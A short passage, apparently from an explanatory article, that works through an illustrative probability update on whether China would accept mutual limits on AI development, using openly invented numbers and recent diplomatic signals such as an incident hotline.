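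The official who puts the probability that China would accept limits at 20% might assume a 15% chance that China would have publicly offered to match an American slowdown if it would accept limits, and a 2% chance that it would have made the offer as a bluff if it would refuse them. On these assumptions, the lack of an offer is 85% likely in the first case and 98% likely in the second, so the estimate falls to about 18%. It rises to 21% if the official also assumes that China is 1.2 times as likely to agree to the incident channel if it would accept limits. The ratio is small because China would probably want a hotline even if it would refuse limits.

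These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and Xu's remark about speeding up would lower the result a little. Bessent's account of the military understanding would raise it if Beijing confirmed the understanding in writing, because that would limit the use of AI beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, though not how powerful the systems may become. The official's estimate should be about the same at the end of the autumn as at the start. A mutual limit with inspections would change it substantially, but neither government had yet proposed one.
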